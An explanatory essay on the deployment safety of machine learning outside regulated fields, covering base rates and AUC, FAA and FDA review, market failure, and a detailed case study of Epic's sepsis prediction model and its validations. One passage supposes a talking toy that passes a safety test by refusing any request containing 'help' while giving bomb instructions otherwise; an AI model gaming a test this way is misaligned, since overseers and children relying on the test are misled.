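# Deployment safety of machine learning outside regulated domains

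## What has to be checked before a model is deployed, and who checks it

In machine learning, developers build software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The model takes in data about a case, such as a patient's vital signs or a job application, and returns a score, a label or text. Deployment means using the model on real people or decisions, as opposed to testing it. Deployment safety is the effort to limit the harm when a deployed model is wrong or people use its output badly.

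A regulated domain is a field in which a public authority must approve a product, or can order its withdrawal on safety grounds, under rules made for that field. Aircraft and the riskier medical devices are the standard examples. Most machine learning runs outside these domains and depends on self-policing, which means that the developer, seller or user of a system sets the safety standard, runs the tests and judges the results. Often two companies share this job, a vendor that sells the system and a deployer that uses it on people, and each may assume that the other has done the testing.

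### What a deployment decision has to settle

Before a model is deployed, someone should know whether it does its stated task with the people and in the setting where it will be used, who bears the consequences of each kind of error, what happens when it fails, and who can stop it. A good score on the developer's own data is evidence for only part of this. A model that works on one hospital's records can do badly at another, where the patients differ and the staff record things differently. To check for this problem, people independent of the developer should test the model on data from a place or population that the developer did not use, which is called external validation.

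A model's false positives and false negatives can harm different people. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how the testing company ETS used voice recognition in 2015 to find foreign students in Britain who had sent someone else to sit their English exam. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the method. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1% to 30%. Some 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won. Missing a cheat did the Home Office little harm, but a student who was falsely matched could lose the right to stay in the country. The Home Office chose how to use the results, yet it bore almost none of the harm from false matches.

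*Safety* (2024), a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning products, treats every model as an unreliable component and argues that safety depends on the whole system around it. The chapter borrows an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst but make any explosion worse, because the tank bursts at a higher pressure. A relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Raising a model's accuracy is like thickening the wall. The smoke and carbon monoxide detector that Nest Labs recalled in 2014 lacked a safeguard like the valve. A wave of the hand silenced the alarm, the sensor could mistake other movements for a wave, and nothing kept the detector on when that happened.

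The power to stop a system can also exist formally but not in practice. When Idaho used a formula to limit Medicaid help for people with developmental disabilities, the officials who heard appeals considered it "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the quality of the formula's results.

### The measures

Suppose a system screens people for something such as a disease, a weapon or a shoplifting record. Each person is either a true case or a harmless one, and the system either flags them or does not. This gives four counts: true positives (TP, true cases flagged), false negatives (FN, true cases missed), false positives (FP, harmless cases flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless cases not flagged).

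| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone screened | How common the thing is among those screened |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of true cases that the system flags |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless cases that the system flags |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged cases that are true cases |

The last of these depends on the other three. With base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

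$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are true cases, it flags 90 of the true cases and 495 of the other 9,900 people. About 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were true cases, two thirds of the same system's alarms would be correct. This share, the positive predictive value, is what matters to a nurse or guard who has to respond to the alarms, and nobody can work it out from a vendor's brochure without knowing the local base rate.

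Vendors and researchers often report another figure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random other case:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score of a true case} > \text{score of another case})$$

The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the base rate or the alarm threshold. For the same reasons, it is a poor guide to how a model will perform in deployment, and a vendor can truthfully publish a high AUC for a product whose alarms are mostly false.

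### Review before sale, and the usual software release

Pre-market review means that an outside authority checks the evidence before a product may be sold. Aviation has the most thorough version. *How it Works* (2026), from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a process with seven phases. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA sets the "certification basis", the rules that this particular design must meet. The manufacturer then plans which test, analysis or inspection will show compliance with each rule, and the FAA evaluates those plans before the main testing starts. FAA staff audit the factory, inspect prototypes and oversee flight tests. The agency issues a type certificate for the design only after these checks, and it issues a separate certificate for production.

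According to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*, the probability of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft system must be no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause such a failure. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* explains that a major change to a certified design needs its own approval. It is illegal to operate a civil aircraft in the United States without an airworthiness certificate, a requirement that the US National Academies trace to a 1926 law.

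Medical devices get lighter treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes by risk, according to its *Overview of Device Regulation*. Most Class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval with clinical data. Most Class II devices need a "510(k)" notification showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and the maker may not sell the device until the FDA agrees. Most Class I devices need neither. Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused, along with certain malfunctions. This is a form of post-market monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence of failures once a product is in use.

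The FDA's review of AI medical devices is easy to overrate, because equivalence to an older product does not prove that patients do better (AuntMinnie, *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). The article covers an August 2026 study that counted 1,357 cleared AI devices and found that developers or researchers had tested three of them on patient outcomes. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, also reported these figures. RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory professionals, summarised an earlier count of 903 devices, in which almost a quarter of the submissions reported no clinical performance study and almost a fifth did not specify whether there had been one. The strongest models of 2026 are not on the FDA's list of AI devices. The list held 1,614 devices in September, and according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved,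 AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), none of them used generative AI or a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots.

A device maker must submit some evidence to someone who can refuse approval, and must report serious failures. A typical software release requires neither. The company's own staff choose the tests, the passing score and the release date, and they can replace the model a week later. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that people presume a system performs well "until there are demonstrated failures", and that in lower-risk sectors a demonstration or a testimonial commonly passes for evidence. The report recommends that manufacturers instead show a system to be sufficiently safe before broad use. That recommendation concerns safety-critical systems, though, and few people would want a spam filter to go through seven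 phases of certification. The hard cases are the systems in between, whose errors won't crash an aircraft but can cause someone to lose a job or a benefit, or to be diagnosed too late.

### How a system escapes scrutiny

In many of those in-between cases, no authority covers the use. For example, a résumé screener or a general chatbot can go on sale in the US without any agency's approval.

In other fields there is an authority, but some products are exempt from its review. The FDA's treatment of Class I devices is one example. US law also excludes some software that advises clinicians, so a hospital alert can run without device review. These exemptions tend to depend on what the maker says the product is for, which gives the maker some say over whether anyone reviews it.

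A law may also cover a system without anyone enforcing it. General law applies much more widely than the rules for any one field. Raji and colleagues list the legal tools available in the United States, including the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against misleading claims about any consumer product, from diet pills to weapons scanners, without proving an intent to deceive. The Commission can also act against practices that cause substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid. But it acts after the sale, and under its main statute it cannot formally fine a company for a first offence. It usually settles for a long-term consent decree and fines later breaches.

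Product liability law lets an injured person sue over a defect even if someone else bought the product. As of 2022, according to Raji and colleagues, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. One reason, which they take from the legal scholar Bryan Choi, is that no amount of testing can guarantee that complex code is free of bugs, so courts struggle to say how much testing would have been enough. Choi proposes borrowing from car cases. Because crashes are inevitable, courts learned to ask how much the car's design added to the injury. Raji and colleagues think many AI cases are simpler because the product failed at its basic function rather than through a subtle bug.

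The remedy depends on which of these gaps applies. If no authority covers a use, only a new law can bring it under one. If an exemption is too broad, legislators can narrow it without creating a regulator. If a law is not enforced, its enforcers need staff, money and complaints, but people turned down by a model rarely complain when they do not know that a model was involved.

### Systems that do not work

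Raji and colleagues started from a spreadsheet of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals helped compile. They kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a technology presented as AI or data-driven caused the reported harm. They labelled each case by cause, revising the labels as they went, and arrived at four groups.

| Group | Kinds of failure | Example |
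|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Impossible in concept; impossible in practice | Software that claims to infer "criminality" from a face |
| Engineering failures | Bad design; bad implementation; missing safety features | Idaho's benefit formula, whose builders had to discard two-thirds of their records because of data errors |
| Post-deployment failures | Changed conditions; deliberate attacks; unplanned uses | Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's face searches on unsuitable photographs |
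| Communication failures | False or overstated claims; selling for the wrong purpose | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that dozens of accountants did mostly by hand |

The spreadsheet includes only failures that reached the press, so it cannot show how often deployed systems fail or which group of failures is largest in practice. It is useful for the range of causes it covers, several of which no test of the model would catch. For example, the Las Vegas system might have passed any reasonable test on good photographs.

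Raji and colleagues argue that the debate over AI policy rests on a "functionality assumption", in which critics and regulators ask whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse but take for granted that it works. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines which found few that acknowledged AI might not work as advertised. Their clearest example is audits of hiring software. These mostly check the four-fifths rule, under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. They rarely check whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that chose applicants at random would pass. Raji and colleagues say that if a product does not work, the decision is easy because there are no benefits to weigh against its harms.

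Part of the 2022 paper's argument is out of date. It called worries about losing control of highly capable AI extremely premature because a system must work before it can work too well, and it pointed to language models that had trouble with misspellings and negation. By late 2026 the leading models write working software and prove research-level theorems, so nobody can still dismiss those worries by saying that the technology does not work.

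The claim is much stronger when applied to particular products. A stronger model cannot recover crime data that nobody collected, and no model can infer criminality from a face if the face does not carry that information. Greater capability does not change the base rate at a school entrance or make a police officer choose a better photograph. Many deployed systems are also risk scores and face matchers of modest power, nothing like a frontier model. Communication failures probably happen more easily now, since a buyer who has seen a chatbot do something remarkable may believe almost any claim about a product labeled "AI".

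Policy has also moved partly away from the assumption that models work as designed. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists "product functionality issues" under their own heading among the risks. But in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as concerned mainly with misuse, misalignment and bias, which can all do harm while a model runs as designed. That reading is slightly unfair to the Act, which also requires thorough testing of high-risk systems. The assumption has weakened since 2022 but has not disappeared.

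### Why buyers do not sort it out

Bad products can stay on the market when buyers cannot tell them from good ones. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why, using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their cars are good or "lemons", but buyers cannot tell, so both kinds must sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car, so owners of good cars keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and so does the price.

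Good software can disappear from the market when buyers cannot tell it from bad software. Suppose a good screening tool is worth 100 to a buyer and a bad one 20, and half the tools on the market are bad. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 60, the average value. If a good tool costs 70 to build and test, its maker loses at least 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers learn to expect only bad tools and offer 20. Each good tool would have been worth 30 more than it cost to make, and that value is lost. With these numbers, good tools survive only if they make up at least five-eighths of the market, the share at which the average tool is worth 70. If testing accounts for 20 of the 70, a company that skips it spends only 50 and can make 10 by selling at 60, so testing is the natural thing to cut.

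In Akerlof's own model, nobody trades, even though both sides could gain from every sale. The quality $x$ of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth $x$ to its owner and $1.5x$ to a buyer. At a price $p$ of up to 2, only owners with $x \le p$ will sell, so the average car on offer has quality $p/2$ and is worth $0.75p$ to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price above 2, the average car is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

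Akerlof's theory fits machine learning imperfectly because his sellers know the quality of what they sell, whereas a vendor that never tested its model on outside data may know hardly more than the customer. When both sides are equally ignorant, the theory predicts that trade continues at a price for average quality. Good tools then stay on the market, but a vendor that cannot prove good results to buyers gains little by finding out whether its own tool is good.

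Akerlof also lists what keeps such markets working: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again; chains; and licensing, of which pre-market review is a strong form. For machine learning, the first two offer less protection than they appear to. Implied warranties cover a product unfit for its purpose, but as Raji and colleagues note, the buyer recovers roughly the price of the sale, and other law governs injuries to other people. The threat of losing repeat business disciplines a seller only if the buyer notices the failure, and an employer never sees how the applicants its software rejected would have performed. The person hurt by a false alarm is usually not the customer, so they can't retaliate by not buying again.

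Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in an experiment, reported in *When Life Gives You AI*. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, on skin cancer images, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. Participants could hand any decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were "lemons", or low-quality systems. Without information on quality, participants barely improved over time at judging how many lemons there were. They overestimated the number when lemons were few and underestimated it when lemons were common. People who were shown each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, delegated about as often but chose better systems. Their earnings rose clearly when lemons were few or moderately common, but hardly at all when lemons were most common. Another group saw all the quality information and could pick a system that was right 90% of the time, yet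 delegated only 58% of decisions.

The pool of systems changed after every decision, so participants could not return to one that had worked well for them. The experiment therefore did not test brand reputation, and it included no sellers who might leave the market. It does suggest that a little honest disclosure helps buyers. But disclosure may not stay honest when sellers write it themselves, as they do in model cards (a developer's short description of a model and its limits). Erlei and colleagues cite a good deal of economic research in which sellers selectively publish flattering information.

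### Whether a test can predict anything

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that even if an authority demanded tests for deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, passing them would prove little. They say a regulator's test is useful only when a causal theory links its result to later performance. In a crash test, for example, force equals mass times acceleration ($F = m \times a$), so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed, where the deceleration and hence the force are smaller. Similarly, when a drug's dose scales with body weight, doctors can learn something about future patients from a trial on patients of similar weight. A deep learning model, however, has billions of internal values that nobody set by hand, and there is no theory for predicting which features of a new input will matter.

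A regulator might test a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the test happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does, a model can get full marks by refusing any request that contains "help", and then give bomb instructions to a child who leaves the word out. Some argue that a bigger test would not fix this, because it may contain another accidental pattern. They accept that cars and drugs can also behave unexpectedly, but say that scientists respond to those surprises by correcting the theory, and that machine learning has no theory to correct.

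The crash-test comparison is less straightforward than it seems. In the 1990s, front airbags killed children and small adults in low-speed American crashes, where the simple formula predicts safety. The formula covers only one dimension of a crash, and regulators learned about the others from casualties. Drug trials also depend less on causal theory than the dosing example implies. Doctors use drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Sampling justifies this, because trial results carry over if the trial patients resemble future patients. Sampling also works for models. A hospital that draws 1,000 true cases at random from its own records can estimate a model's sensitivity to within about two percentage points without knowing how the model works, as long as next year's patients resemble last year's.

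So the objection is strongest where that condition fails. It fails for the toy, and for any chatbot, because no sample represents everything people may type, and some of them are trying to break it. It also fails when developers tune a model against the same test until it passes, a problem that Stanovsky and colleagues raise. Fresh test data held by an independent party would reduce that problem. But for a narrow task in a stable setting, their claim that no benchmark of any size can indicate future behaviour is too strong.

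They propose that where a malfunction would be grave, regulators should forbid the model to act without an accountable human, and elsewhere should require warning labels like those on cigarettes. They admit that the human may become a "rubber stamp", and the Idaho appeals officials show how easily that happens. Aviation's rule against single faults requires an aircraft to survive the failure of any one part, so the parts don't all have to behave predictably. A tester can check something similar in a product built around a model. *Safety* suggests deliberately injecting wrong predictions into a running system to check that its builders' safeguards work. The tester has to understand the system around the model, but not the model itself. The test suits a hospital alert, which can go wrong only by missing a case or raising a false alarm, far better than a chatbot, whose possible wrong outputs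 nobody can list.

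## Epic's sepsis alert: hospital software used without device review

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so hospitals want software that warns them of it. The best-known sepsis alert comes from Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that sells electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to store patients' notes, test results and orders.

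### How the model works and how it spread

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model uses logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. It multiplies each item of a patient's data $x_i$, such as a vital sign or a drug order, by a weight $w_i$, and turns the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Epic trained the model on the records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The software updates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8.

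Epic's model often replaced a crude alert. Many hospitals had screened for sepsis with SIRS, a checklist of inflammation signs that labour or pregnancy can also trigger. Aquino (2019) quotes a laboratory director at Saint Louis University Hospital on that alert: "That thing fired all the time." Epic says in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* that its model identified more patients correctly than SIRS and raised fewer alerts.

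Hospitals could start using Epic's sepsis model without buying or installing much. About 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software in 2021, so they already had the patient data and the screens for showing alerts, and Epic did not charge for the model. By then, 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it. They relied on Epic's own accuracy figures, an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

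### The Michigan test

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They compared its scores at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 with the cases of sepsis later recorded there. The data covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552, or 7%, involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that, at the hospital's threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value was 12%. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

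For every 1,000 hospitalisations, that works out as follows (rounding puts some totals out by one).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Counting all 22 correct alerts would overstate the benefit, because staff had often recognised the illness themselves. About 17 of the 22 patients received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards, which leaves 5 for whom the alert might have made a difference (183 in the whole study). Of the 44 patients the model missed, staff treated 60% in time and were late with about 18. So clinicians were slow to treat roughly 23 patients in every 1,000, and the model flagged about a fifth of them. Staff would have had to look at 181 flagged patients to reach those 5.

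The workload also depends on how often staff respond. If they examined each flagged patient only once, they would examine eight patients for every case of sepsis during the stay. If they re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109 examinations per case.

Epic disputed the conclusions in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their low threshold suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also said that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The researchers had cited the same 183 patients as evidence of how little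 the model added.

The threshold argument is weak. Epic's suggested range included 6, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than the two-thirds of cases already missed. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the gap between AUCs of 0.63 and 0.76, since the AUC does not depend on it. Epic had a stronger case against the charge of secrecy, at least toward its customers, because their administrators could see the full formula and the accuracy measurements, though patients and outside researchers could not.

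Epic's best evidence comes from a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, that assigned patients at random. Emergency staff and pharmacists who received the alert gave antibiotics sooner, and patients did better without an increase in harmful treatment, according to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the falls in deaths after launch that Epic also cited from Prisma Health and Yale. A poor predictor could still help if it prompts staff to act on a suspicion they already have, although a simpler reminder might do the same.

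### How both sets of figures could be right

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis. He and the company had measured different things. Training and testing a model requires labelling past patients as having had sepsis or not, and no blood test is definitive. Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis. Billing habits vary between hospitals and departments, and a case that doctors never recognised may not be billed as sepsis. Singh's team instead used a definition close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), based on signs and test results in the patient's record.

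The time chosen as the start of sepsis also mattered. Epic used the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that such a model learns to predict the cases clinicians catch, at the moment they catch them, when clinicians are known to miss some. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which created a problem researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 9:00, the score jumps at 9:15, and the patient meets the formal definition at 9:55. A tester who counts every score before 9:55 will credit the model with a warning 40 minutes ahead, though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

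Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the model's accuracy depended on which scores were counted. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and used each patient's highest score up to a chosen cut-off time. With all scores up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. Counting only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis reduced it to 0.62, almost exactly the 2021 result. When they also excluded scores after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of those orders came before the patient met the definition. At this last cut-off, only 5% of alerts were correct, about the same as the share of all patients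 who developed sepsis, so an alert provided almost no information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the software may be "cribbing doctors' suspicions".

Epic's published range therefore falls within the range of results that the same model can produce at Michigan under different counting rules. This shows that a buyer could not interpret Epic's figure without knowing the cut-off, but it does not prove that Epic counted late scores. The strictest test also put the model at some disadvantage, because less data was available before treatment and patients who never developed sepsis often had days in which to reach a high score.

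### The redesigned model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

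In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, a real improvement on the earlier version and, this time, at least in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The AUC barely fell when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the illness.

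Part of the apparent rise from 0.63 comes from the change of test, though. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on these same patients. The new test included people who only visited the emergency department, most of whom are easy to rule out. It also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic says the model is unreliable for them. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a setting that caught 60% of the rest would have caught only about 42% of the total. The model would still flag about 190 of every 1,000 encounters there at that setting, and 13% of those alerts would be correct. Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so alerts that prompted those steps could have created some of the recorded cases that the model then appeared to predict. Wong and colleagues looked for a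 rise in recorded sepsis after the launch and found none.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running the new model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system, without showing anyone its scores. They then applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. The CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases, Medicare's quality measure (SEP-1) 2,366, and Sepsis-3 5,832. The model's AUC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition. The choice of patients mattered more. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for everyone but only 0.75 for people admitted through the emergency department, the patients a ward nurse has to watch. The overall figure also dropped to 0.75 when they ignored scores from after the first lactate order, though not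 when they used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing the model at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. Testers usually keep only each patient's highest score before sepsis began. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every score separately, which is closer to how staff see them during a shift, most of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared.

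| Model and hospitals | Counting rule | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, Michigan (Kamran and colleagues) | All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| | Scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 |
| | Scores before treatment or tests as well | 0.47 |
| New version, Mass General Brigham (Dutta and colleagues) | Medicare quality measure | 0.94 |
| | Sepsis-3 | 0.89 |
| | CDC surveillance definition | 0.85 |
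| | Sepsis-3, only patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 |
| New version, Tufts (Tuttle and colleagues) | Each patient's highest score | 0.86 |
| | Every score separately | 0.62 |

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports a study of nine hospitals, in which the old model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to pick out among very sick patients, so such models may be most useful at hospitals with milder cases. But those hospitals also have fewer sepsis cases, which lowers the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. In Wong and colleagues' data, MetroHealth had the highest AUC, 0.92, and 20% of its alerts were correct. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85, but 26% of its alerts were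 correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss most of its cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

Other Epic models also fell short. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, pooled 22 outside validations of the company's models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model and 0.70 for one that predicts readmission. Both results, and that of a model for end-of-life care, fell below the range of uncertainty around Epic's own figures. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and adjust them locally. That is a fair point, but hospitals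 have been slow to switch. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Rewards for switching it on

In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems as much as $1 million for adopting its algorithms. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises the investigation and Epic's response. The money comes through the Honor Roll, a programme Epic started in 2017 to reward hospitals for adopting its recommended features. Epic said the programme was voluntary. It required a model for early prediction of sepsis, but a hospital could use another vendor's or build its own.

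Hospitals' own announcements confirm the payments. Michigan Medicine, whose researchers later tested the model, received a $440,000 credit against future Epic bills, according to the University of Michigan's *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions* (2018). The programme still exists. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* reports a $755,000 grant to a Louisiana health system, and Temple Health announced one of $418,000. The listed criteria include ease of use for nurses, data exchange and "staying current", but the announcements do not give an amount for any one feature. Epic therefore rewarded hospitals for a package that included sepsis prediction, but nobody has shown that it paid a set price for using its own sepsis model.

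The incentive is strong even if Epic's account is accurate. A hospital that needed a sepsis model to qualify could switch on Epic's free one, or pay for a rival and connect it to Epic's records. Testing the model would take staff time and earn nothing, and after a bad result the hospital would have to look for another model. Each hospital that switches it on also makes the model look better established to the next. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told STAT that if Epic boasts of adoption rates while "essentially paying for adoptions", the rates are weaker evidence about the product. The sums are small for a large hospital system, though, and many hospitals would probably have adopted a free model anyway, since the government judges them on their sepsis care.

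### Whether a sepsis alert is a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, removed some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition needs no FDA review before sale. Software for clinicians must meet four criteria to be excluded.

1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment that takes measurements from the body. The FDA counts hourly pulse readings as a pattern, but generally not vital signs taken at separate visits.
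2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a potassium result in a patient's record.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. In the FDA's view, software that issues a specific diagnosis or directive does more than recommend.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

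The FDA explained how it interprets these criteria in September 2022 and revised its guidance on January 6, 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software that supported time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, but the revision drops that rule. The FDA also now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

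Lawyers disagreed about how the FDA's 2026 guidance affected urgent alerts. In JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, one firm concluded that the FDA had retreated from treating time pressure as a factor and so widened the exemption. Another, writing in the National Law Review, noted that the third criterion still referred to time-critical software and wondered whether that was an oversight. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argued that urgent software remains a device.

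The guidance supports Hardian. On January 29 the FDA issued a corrected version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. But the FDA still addresses such decisions under the fourth criterion. It says software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet that criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It adds that people rely more on automated advice when they are in a hurry. Its list of device software includes a program that analyses patient information to detect "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. The new leniency towards single recommendations does not exempt such a program, because it also fails the fourth criterion.

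The FDA considers a sepsis alert a device. Its guidance is not binding, and the Act does not mention time pressure, so a vendor could argue in court that an alert is not a device if the clinician can see what drove the score. Epic's disclosure of its formula to hospital administrators would only partly support that argument, because the legal test concerns what the professional treating the patient can review.

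The FDA first cleared an AI system for detecting sepsis in April 2024, according to a news report listed in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency an Epic Deception*. Epic's model had by then been in hospitals for about six years. The Michigan researchers blamed "loose federal regulations" for its spread. That description was reasonable before 2022, when the exemption was unclear. Since then the FDA has been clear about its position on alerts like this one but has not enforced it.

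### Whether the exemption is a good idea

The exemption makes sense for most of the software it covers. Hospitals use thousands of reminders, drug-interaction warnings and links to guidelines, and a trained person can check nearly all of them at a glance. Reviewing each one would take up FDA staff time and delay useful changes. A hospital waiting for a better sepsis model, for example, might have kept the SIRS alert that fired constantly. A model that each hospital trains on its own patients also doesn't fit well with a process that approves a single product once. FDA clearance doesn't guarantee a benefit either, since few cleared AI devices have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

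Much of this defence relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors, but the sepsis alert shows that they cannot always do so. A nurse can recognise that a drug warning is irrelevant, but cannot tell from a score of 7 that the model is reacting to the antibiotics the doctor has just ordered. Discovering that requires thousands of records. Hospitals have those records, yet many install such models without testing them, as Wong and colleagues note. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists who could do this testing. A large university hospital can afford them far more easily than a small rural one.

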